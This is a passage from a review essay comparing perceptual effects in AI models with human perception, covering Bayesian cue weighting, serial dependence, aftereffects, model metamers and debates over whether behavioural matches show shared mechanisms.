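A good fit does not show that a model weighs evidence by its reliability. The static observer's average answer is a straight line with a slope of 1 − w, and a model biased toward mid-range numbers would produce the same line. Ma and colleagues therefore also tested whether w changes in the right direction when the conditions change. It should increase when they blur the images by a constant or a growing amount, give the model a longer history of trials, state the range of recent values, or tell the model that the data are noisy and that it should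 behave like a Bayesian observer.

The Bayesian consistency score adds one point for each change that raises w or leaves it the same, and subtracts one for each change that lowers it. A change scores zero if w ends up above 0.9, because the stimulus then has almost no effect on the model's judgment. With five changes and three tasks, the total can range from −15 to 15. The reported scores add up to 11.9 for GPT-5 Mini, 10.9 for Llama 4 Maverick, and only 0.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

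However, the rule is lenient. A model that reads the stimulus almost perfectly has a w near zero in every condition, and it earns a point each time w does not drop. This may explain some of GPT-5 Mini's high score. Telling a model to behave like a Bayesian observer also tests instruction-following as much as perception. The blurred images are more informative because the prompt contains no instruction to trust them less. When Ma and colleagues put a deliberately biased range for earlier values in the prompt, the models' errors generally grew, so the models were using the information even when it was wrong.

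### Combining text and an image

When a model receives a stimulus as text and as an image, it has two cues to the same quantity. The best way to combine two independent, unbiased estimates is to weight each by its precision. Suppose that a model's estimates of a marker's position have a standard deviation of 0.05 from text and 0.10 from an image. The precisions are 1/0.05² = 400 and 1/0.10² = 100, so

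w(text) = 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8

w(image) = 100 / (400 + 100) = 0.2

If the estimate from the text is 0.60 and the estimate from the image is 0.70, the combined estimate is 0.62. Its standard deviation is 1/√500, or about 0.045, slightly better than with text alone. Averaging the two equally would give a standard deviation of 0.056, which is worse than ignoring the image. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks found that people combine sight and touch in a roughly optimal way.

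The improvement depends on the errors being independent. If the errors in this example had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the image would be zero. Correlated errors are plausible in a model, because the same network turns each cue into a number and may have the same bias toward round numbers each time.

GPT-5 Mini had the largest gap in accuracy between text and images. In the path task, its error was 0.01 with text and 0.2 with images, on a scale where always guessing the middle of the range scores 1. If we treat these errors as standard deviations, the image should get a weight of about 1 in 400. But when GPT-5 Mini had both cues, its answers depended noticeably on the image, and it combined the cues less efficiently than its accuracy would suggest.

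GPT-5 Mini may have scored so well on text because it could calculate the distance exactly from the list of moves. It was the only model whose reasoning Ma and colleagues could not switch off. This may also explain the failure. A person with a ruler and a rough visual impression would trust the ruler, but GPT-5 Mini apparently either gave its calculation too little weight or did not always do the calculation when it also had a picture. The answers alone are not enough to tell which.

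Many models did adjust in an easier case, relying less on the images in the line-ratio task when Ma and colleagues blurred them. Precision weighting predicts this change, but the change requires a model only to detect the blur, not to estimate how much it reduces precision.

Llama 4 Maverick did better with both cues than the optimal weighted average of its separate answers. Ma and colleagues suggest that it combines cues in a nonlinear way that may be more efficient than people's. But a model that receives both cues in one prompt can, for example, use the text to work out what the picture shows instead of making two estimates and averaging them. One of the two reference methods is also easy to beat, because it sets the weights by how much the model's answers vary instead of how wrong they are. It would treat a model that gives nearly the same answer to every picture as very reliable with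 pictures.

### Serial dependence learned from noise

If a pull towards earlier items is a way of coping with unreliable evidence, a network should learn it only when its evidence is unreliable. In *Serial Dependence Emerges from Optimizing Vision for Noise Robustness*, Higashi, Sugihara and Tanaka (2026) tested this with small vision-only networks. Each network learned to reconstruct clean video frames from noisy ones and carried a memory from one frame to the next. The researchers then froze the weights, so an earlier frame could affect a later one only through this memory, much as an earlier item can affect a language model only through its context.

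Each network received five striped patches with random tilts. When a network was trained without noise, its reconstruction of the last patch was biased towards the previous patch's tilt by only 0.03°, which was not significant. With training noise, the bias grew steadily from 0.51° at the lowest noise level to 2.90° at the highest. Networks trained with noise also shifted a dot towards the previous dot's position, by 0.61 pixels when the two were 7 pixels apart and by 0.15 pixels when they were 25 apart. The network trained without noise showed no such bias.

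Higashi and colleagues compared 100 networks trained at a middle noise level with two groups of people:

| Bias towards | Networks | 20 people | 83 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous tilt | 1.81° | 1.75° | 2.73° |
| The tilt before that | 0.41° | 0.25° | 2.12° |
| The tilt three back | 0.18° | 0.16° | 0.47° |

The match with the smaller group is close, but the size of the bias depends on the training noise, so some noise level was bound to match the human average. The fast decline is better evidence, because the researchers did not fit it to the human data. The decline is much slower in the larger group, even after correcting for the similarity between successive responses.

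The controlled comparison between noise levels is the strongest part of the study, and nothing similar exists for language models. Language models receive text without noise, so training on it gives them less reason to blend one item with the next. A transformer can also attend to each earlier item separately instead of keeping a single blended memory. Serial dependence should therefore appear mainly when a model is unsure of the stimulus, as with a blurred image. The stronger Bayesian evidence for images in BayesBench is consistent with this, but does not distinguish a pull towards the last item from a pull towards the middle.

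The prompts in BayesBench contained both the earlier stimuli and the model's earlier answers, so it is also unclear which of them causes any such pull. Replacing the model's recorded answers while keeping the stimuli the same would settle this. The vision networks showed no repulsion, even in conditions where people sometimes do. Higashi and colleagues suggest that repulsion might appear in networks trained to detect changes or to tell similar stimuli apart.

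### Do earlier verdicts attract or repel the next one?

In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models for yes/no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals. Each item followed 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, which were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. Temkit reports that most models moved towards the majority verdict, and that 5 earlier verdicts had as much effect as 50. Temkit also reports that the effect was about twice as large for items on which a model was very uncertain.

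The direction of this effect is doubtful because Temkit's formula and interpretation disagree. The formula measures the rise in the probability of the majority verdict, so the average score of −0.113 after a history of mostly "no" should mean that "no" became less likely. Temkit interprets it as a shift towards "no". In a separate measurement of answer probabilities on the code task, "yes" became more likely after both kinds of history in GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B. An evenly split history, which Temkit also scored by the probability of "no", had nearly the same effect (−0.101) as one of mostly "no". Much of the change may therefore come from having any history at all.

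Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, gives a clearer picture of the direction. Armstrong put two different questions about the same thing to 22 open models, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?", and wrote the model's first answer for it. The effect of the first answer on the second is

κ = log-odds of "yes" after a first "yes" − log-odds of "yes" after a first "no"

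The two conversations differ in a single token, so that token must cause the difference. A negative κ means that a first "yes" made a second "yes" less likely. In 15 of the 19 models trained to follow instructions, κ was negative for more than half of each model's 1,800 held-out question pairs. In the three base models, κ was positive for 63% to 93% of the pairs.

A negative κ may only mean that the model's answers are consistent, because calling chess a sport is a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But consistency can't explain why κ changed with the prompt in one version of Qwen3-4B. On the same questions, κ was positive for 12% of the pairs when the prompt asked the model to answer as a survey participant, and for 81% when the prompt made it a helpful assistant.

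Armstrong traced the effect to one direction in each model's activations, which separates a first answer of "yes" from "no" whatever the topic. Removing this direction from a range of layers left at most 17% of the effect in any model, while removing a random direction left at least 75%. In the version of Qwen3-4B whose effect reversed, pushing the activations along this direction towards "yes" made "yes" less likely for 96% of the second questions, compared with none in the base model. The first answer therefore leaves a similar trace in every model, and training and the prompt determine how it affects the second answer.

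This looks more like a shift in criterion than a change in how the model represents chess. In a few models, removing the direction also changed many answers to single questions. In the ordinary Qwen3-4B, for example, a third of these answers switched between "yes" and "no". Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general tendency to answer one way or the other. If so, a negative κ is a tendency to alternate answers and doesn't require a change in any perceived quantity.

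### Has anyone shown a repulsive aftereffect?

No published study seems to have shown a true repulsive aftereffect in a language model. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the nearest result. Four older models scored how relevant passages were to a search query, from 0 to 3. Each batch began with passages whose correct score was either 3 or 0, and both kinds of batch ended with the same passages, whose correct score was 2. With four passages in each part, GPT-4 scored the final passages lower after highly relevant ones than after irrelevant ones for nine of the ten queries. The other three models did so for eight. Human assessors show the same bias.

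The scores moved away from the earlier items, as in an aftereffect, but the models could have represented the final passages in the same way and used the scale differently. For example, a passage that deserves a 2 looks ordinary in a batch full of 3s. Marks and Vollberg's ratings show how easily a model adapts its use of a scale to the rest of the prompt. The direction of the shift also varied, as Llama-2-70B gave slightly higher scores after the highly relevant passages when each part had eight passages.

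A better experiment would use a standard that the context can't redefine, such as vertical. One could show a vision-language model several lines tilted to the right, without asking anything about them, and then ask whether a nearly vertical line leans left or right. The earlier lines should come without questions because, in people, making decisions about earlier items tends to pull later judgments towards those items. An aftereffect would make the model call a vertical line left-leaning and would shift the whole psychometric function sideways. Serial dependence would shift it the other way. Swapping the meanings of the answer letters in half of the trials, as Kumaran and colleagues did, would cancel a preference for one letter. Repeating the experiment with earlier lines tilted to the left should reverse the shift.

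Such an experiment could still miss repulsion inside the model. Sheehan and Serences (2022), in *Attractive serial dependence overcomes repulsive neuronal adaptation*, scanned people's brains while they judged orientations. The participants' reports moved towards the previous orientation, but the activity in their visual cortex moved away from it. Sheehan and Serences explain this with a model in which later processing more than offsets the repulsion. A language model could likewise represent a line as tilted away from earlier ones and still give an answer that moves towards them. Researchers could detect this by training a probe for tilt on lines shown alone, then applying it to the same lines after a series of tilted ones.

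## Where does the comparison with human perception break down?

Aftereffects in people depend on neurons that respond less after exposure. A language model has no such neurons, so even an aftereffect as large as a person's would need a different explanation. Models also differ from people in their input, their sources of error and what they have learned, and each difference rules out a particular inference.

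### A model without a sense organ

Human vision starts from poor data. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (DNNs are deep neural networks), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues list facts that a theory of vision must explain. The retina has a large blind spot, and it picks up fine detail and colour only within about two degrees of the visual field, roughly the width of a thumbnail at arm's length. People move their eyes about three times a second, and the brain has to combine the glimpses and work out the true sizes and colours of objects from an image that changes with distance and lighting. Bowers and colleagues attribute illusions of size, colour and motion to the mechanisms that do this.

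This problem doesn't arise for a text model. A prompt containing "200" gives the value directly, so the model doesn't have to correct for distance or lighting. Even if a model's comparisons of written numbers follow Weber's law, then, we can't infer that it shares a sensory process with people. It could still share a later stage, since people's comparisons of written digits also depend on the values. The right human data to compare with a text model's are therefore comparisons of written digits rather than thresholds for weight or brightness.

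A vision-language model and a person looking at the same photograph receive different visual data. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, notes that human vision is sharp and coloured at the centre but blurred and nearly colour-blind towards the edges, while a digital image may have the same resolution everywhere. This difference can lead the person and the model to give different answers about the photograph.

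### Thresholds without sensory noise

An experimenter partly sets the size of a model's threshold by choosing how to make its answers vary, but no instruction can turn off the noise in a person's nervous system. Suppose that the difference between a model's answer scores grows with the logarithm of the ratio between two quantities, and that sampling at temperature T = 1 gives a Weber fraction of 0.20. The same model would have a Weber fraction of about 0.12 at T = 0.6 and about 0.44 at T = 2. Only the last of these three values falls outside the human range that Cacioli cites, 0.10 to 0.25.

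A threshold in the human range is poor evidence that a model has humanlike precision. A safer approach is to keep the source of variation fixed and compare how the threshold changes across stimulus levels.

### Perceptual knowledge from text

People blind from birth can learn a good deal about colour from conversation. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) tested how much language models can learn about the senses from text. The researchers asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, loudness levels, consonants, tastes and instrument sounds. The models saw only written descriptions, such as a six-character code for a colour, and three example ratings from people. The researchers averaged ten model ratings for each pair and compared the averages with human data.

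The correlations reached 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for instrument sounds. The ratings also had some of the finer structure of human perception. Similarity fell as two notes moved apart but jumped at exactly 12 semitones, an octave, as it does for Western listeners. When Marjieh and colleagues mapped GPT-4's colour ratings, with similar colours close together, the colours formed the colour wheel.

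GPT-4's training included images, but this probably doesn't explain its advantage over the other two models. Its advantage over their average was about the same for colour (0.15) as for pitch and taste (0.16 each) and consonants (0.14). Memorised data can't explain the results for pitch and consonants either, because the researchers had only recently collected those human ratings.

The three highest correlations all involve stimuli that lie on a physical scale, so a model could do well by comparing numbers, whereas tastes and instruments have only names. Marjieh and colleagues are too generous in considering GPT-4 on a par with people for consonants. They base this on its correlation of 0.57, which exceeds the 0.46 between two halves of the human participants. But averages over half the participants are noisy, and a perfect predictor of the full human average would reach at least 0.68, the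 square root of 0.46.

In a second experiment, the models chose names for 330 colours from a list of 15. When the prompt was in Russian, GPT-4 divided the blues into a lighter and a darker category, as Russian speakers do, although the colour codes were the same as in the English prompts. It also called 46 colours turquoise, compared with 15 for people. A later study, *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), had GPT models rate how strongly people experience things through each sense. The larger models came close to the human ratings, but every model differed from people more than people differed from one another.

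Marjieh and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains. Humanlike answers about how things look or sound are therefore weak evidence that a model perceives them in a humanlike way. Using new stimuli doesn't remove this problem, because models can do more than recall famous figures. For example, a model that has learned the colour wheel can apply it to a pair of colours that no text has compared.

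### Viewing time and eye movements

Devinck and colleagues showed people lines for a quarter of a second, whereas a model has the whole stimulus in its context until it answers. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) point out in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that stimulus timing has no direct equivalent in an algorithm that keeps no state, so any comparison of accuracy has to account for how long people looked. A model that is more accurate than people who saw the stimulus briefly may not be more accurate than people who can look for ten seconds.

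Extra computation is a model's closest equivalent to extra time. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) tested a model that can repeat its internal processing before answering. They gave it a sentence about someone who was making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. The missing word named the thing that was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks". But repeated processing is more like thinking for longer than looking for longer, so it can't simply replace presentation time.

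Eye movements matter most for illusory motion. Funke and colleagues note that people see the rotating snakes turn only if they blink or make small eye movements. The video-prediction network that reproduced the illusion had nothing like eye movements, so they infer that it used a different mechanism. The same reasoning applies to Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose answers about the direction of rotation were almost perfect. Slagter (2023) objects more broadly that human perception is active and guided from the top down, whereas researchers typically build vision networks by feeding them images.

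### When a failure has another cause

A model may fail to tell which of two words has more letters because it received each word as a single token. Low image resolution can cause similar failures. People reliably detect a difference of about 1.5% in the lengths of two lines, which is 3 pixels in 200. If software shrinks a picture from 1,000 pixels across to 250 before the encoder processes it, that difference becomes less than one pixel. The model may then call the lines equal even if it could have compared them at the original resolution. Matched controls with the same small difference can reveal this problem, because the model should fail on those too.

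The task can add a difficulty that only the model faces. Millière and Rathkopf discuss puzzles in which ABC becomes ABE and the model has to change MNO in the same way. Models do well with the ordinary alphabet and worse with a shuffled one. Some researchers conclude that models lack a general ability to draw analogies. Others reply that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which models do badly without tools. In another case, people outperformed models on deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. The models did as well as people or better when the prompt included a few examples.

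### What does a match in behaviour show?

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a network and a person do match. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) examines the claim that deep networks are the best models of human vision. Most of the support for this claim comes from how well networks predict people's errors or brain activity, averaged over large sets of photographs. These averages hide which features produce the match. Objects of one type usually share both shape and texture, so a network that uses texture can predict the responses of a brain that uses shape. Bowers and colleagues call for controlled experiments that vary one feature at a time, and argue that networks account for almost no findings from such experiments in psychology.

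Funke and colleagues trained a network to tell closed outlines from open ones. It was right 99.95% of the time, compared with 88% for people, but that does not mean it had learned what a closed outline is. Its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed colour or width, while people still scored 91% with white lines instead of black. A second network, which could use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels, reached nearly 90% by detecting the loose ends of short lines.

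Bowers and colleagues extend the criticism to language models. One well-known study reported that transformers predict nearly 100% of the explainable variance in brain responses to written sentences. But in three of its four datasets, the explainable variance was only 4% to 10% of the total, and the models also predicted activity in brain areas that don't specialise in language.

The replies mostly question the conclusion, not the evidence. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, argue that networks are a language for stating hypotheses, because for any mechanism, some network can implement it. The failure of one network therefore refutes only that network. They add that networks, unlike verbal theories, make predictions for every possible image, so researchers can search for images that expose their errors. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues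 (2023), in *Let's move forward*, object that Bowers and colleagues offer no alternative models, and defend shared benchmarks. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, recommend keeping deep learning but using tasks closer to what vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing actions. Bowers and colleagues answer that they never proposed abandoning networks and that they object to prediction without explanation.

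Golan and colleagues are right about networks in general, but the fact that some other network might share a human mechanism doesn't support the claim that a particular language model does. Better models also won't necessarily be more humanlike. Linsley and Serre (2023) report in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* that vision networks' strategies are becoming less like those of humans as the networks grow larger. Kieval (2026) argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that generic networks built with few theoretical constraints don't qualify as scientific representations.

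Many experiments on thresholds and illusions already meet Bowers and colleagues' demand for controlled manipulations, since they vary one quantity or reverse one inducer at a time. This solves the averaging problem, but two different mechanisms can still respond to the same manipulation in the same way.

### Equal constraints

Firestone is more concerned with the opposite mistake of inferring a deep difference from a difference in behaviour. The argument uses a distinction from linguistics between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does). For example, babies stare longer at objects that float without support, so they know something about gravity, but poor control of their hands makes them drop their toys as if they didn't.

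According to Firestone, a fair comparison puts similar limits on people and networks. Tiny changes to a picture can make a network misclassify it, but some are too small for an ordinary screen to display, so people can't respond to them. When researchers passed pictures through a model of the retina before several networks classified them, the changes needed to make the networks classify a cat as a dog also made people more likely to see a dog in a brief glimpse. Researchers can also give people a network's limits. Networks classify some meaningless patterns as objects such as a crossword puzzle, which is less strange given that they have to choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from the same kind of list agreed with the networks more often than chance.

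A fair comparison between people and networks sometimes requires different stimuli for each. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the piece shrinks below a certain size. Networks' accuracy had seemed to decline gradually, but that experiment used pieces that suited people. When Funke and colleagues selected pieces that suited the network, its accuracy also dropped sharply. The wording of instructions can matter in a similar way for language models. In Watanabe's study, changing "looks" to "actually" removed nearly all the illusion answers.

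Firestone's example of a difference that survives such adjustments was that networks failed to judge whether two shapes are the same. Soon afterwards, Funke and colleagues pretrained a network on photographs, then trained it on 28,000 examples, and it reached high accuracy on all 23 problems in the relevant test. Bowers and colleagues respond that networks manage such judgments only when the test images resemble the training images. The disagreement has therefore shifted from whether networks can learn the task to how widely they can apply what they learn.

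### Images that only a network treats as the same

Some differences are hard to put down to unfair testing. In colour science, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, created stimuli that are equivalent for a network and asked whether people treat them as equivalent too. They recorded a network's activations f(x₀) at one stage for a photograph x₀. Then they took an image x of random noise and adjusted its pixels step by step to minimise

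‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ / ‖f(x₀)‖

The finished image produces almost the same activations as the photograph at that stage. Later stages depend only on the output of that stage, so they match too, as does the network's final answer. Earlier stages need not match, and the image can look quite different from the photograph.

People then sorted the images into 16 categories. If the network discards only details that people also ignore when recognising objects, people should still be able to do this. Their accuracy fell from stage to stage in all ten vision networks and was close to chance (about 6%) at the latest stages, where many of the images looked like noise. The networks still recognised these images as accurately as the original photographs. Results were similar for two speech networks in a test with 793 possible words. Several of the vision networks ranked near the top of a benchmark for predicting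 brain activity, which supports Bowers and colleagues' doubts about such benchmarks.

Participants' answers to the late-stage images showed no reliable pattern, even though they had a fixed list of labels to choose from. Metamers that people can recognise are necessary for a shared representation but not sufficient, because the network might still be sensitive to changes that people ignore.

Feather and colleagues found that other networks' recognition of a metamer was a good predictor of people's. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. Images matched to a late stage of one network remained unrecognisable, but images matched to several networks at once could look natural. Some improvement was likely anyway, because each added network leaves the image less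 room to differ from the photograph. Changes to training also help. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, helped most, but *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that no method fully closed the gap with human perception.

Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, applied the method to predictions of brain activity. They fitted 80 networks from 15 families to the responses of two visual areas in eight people. Then they made 9,000 images, each made to preserve the responses that one family predicted for a photograph. They measured changes in the predicted responses on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated photographs. The average change was 0.09 for the family an image was made for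 and 0.41 for the other families. Networks fitted to the same brain data can therefore differ in which image changes affect their predictions.

Metamers could also avoid the problem of wording in vision-language models. If two images produce identical vectors at the encoder's output, the language model must give both the same answer probabilities for any question. Researchers could make such a metamer of a Müller-Lyer figure and ask people to compare its lines. If people no longer saw the illusion, the encoder would not be preserving whatever causes the illusion in people.

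### The same laws from different mechanisms

A match in behaviour can still be good evidence that two systems solve a similar problem. Efficient coding and Bayesian theories start from the statistics of the environment and the reliability of the evidence, not from neurons, so they predict the same laws for any system that faces the same statistics under similar limits. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions in Humans and AI*, use this idea to explain why networks trained only to recognise objects sometimes respond to illusions as people do. Brains and networks both have to extract useful information from limited, ambiguous input, and may settle on the same shortcuts.

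Finding a human perceptual effect in a language model is weak evidence that the model shares the human mechanism, because other mechanisms can produce the same effect. If Weber's law had a 95% chance of appearing in a model that shares the human mechanism and an 80% chance in one that doesn't, finding it would multiply the odds of a shared mechanism by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. Odds of 1 to 4 would become only about 1 to 3.4. Bowers and colleagues therefore call for severe tests, which a claim would probably fail if it were false. Theories that explain these effects by the statistics of the input also apply equally to humans and models only if those statistics match, and the frequencies of numbers in text differ from those of lengths or brightnesses in the world.

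An illusion can be informative even if it isn't humanlike. The one caused by the string "@@" has no known counterpart in human vision, but it provided evidence about how Claude 3.5 Haiku measures a line. Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it works differently from people "mechanistic chauvinism". For example, a model could add any numbers correctly by a method that no person uses.

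They also describe failures in which one process in a network interferes with another that works. In small transformers trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), memorised answers still caused errors after the network had learned a general method. A vision-language model would be failing in the same way if a recalled fact overrode its correct estimate of a length.

### Controls for a claim of shared mechanism

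In their checklist, Funke and colleagues ask researchers to align the conditions as far as possible. For an illusion of length, people and models should get the same figures, instructions, practice and answer options. Image resolution has to be high enough for the model to detect the same length differences in plain lines, and the report should state how long people could look. Researchers also need figures whose effect a model could not have learned or worked out from text, and given Marjieh and colleagues' results, redrawing a documented illusion is not enough.

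The judgments should then agree in detail. The bias should depend on the inducers as it does in people, and it should persist through changes that people ignore, such as a new line colour. The network trained on closed outlines would have failed the second check. It also helps to build a model that deliberately works differently, like the network restricted to small patches. If that model produces the same pattern of judgments, the pattern can't identify the mechanism.

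The remaining evidence has to come from inside both the model and the human visual system. Patching can supply it for the model, but the comparison also needs a well-supported account of the human mechanism. The Müller-Lyer illusion has no such account, so nobody can yet show that a model shares its cause. The tilt aftereffect is a better candidate because its standard explanation specifies which channels change. If a model shares that mechanism, exposure to tilted lines should weaken responses in the parts of the network that respond to similar angles, and restoring those responses should remove the aftereffect.
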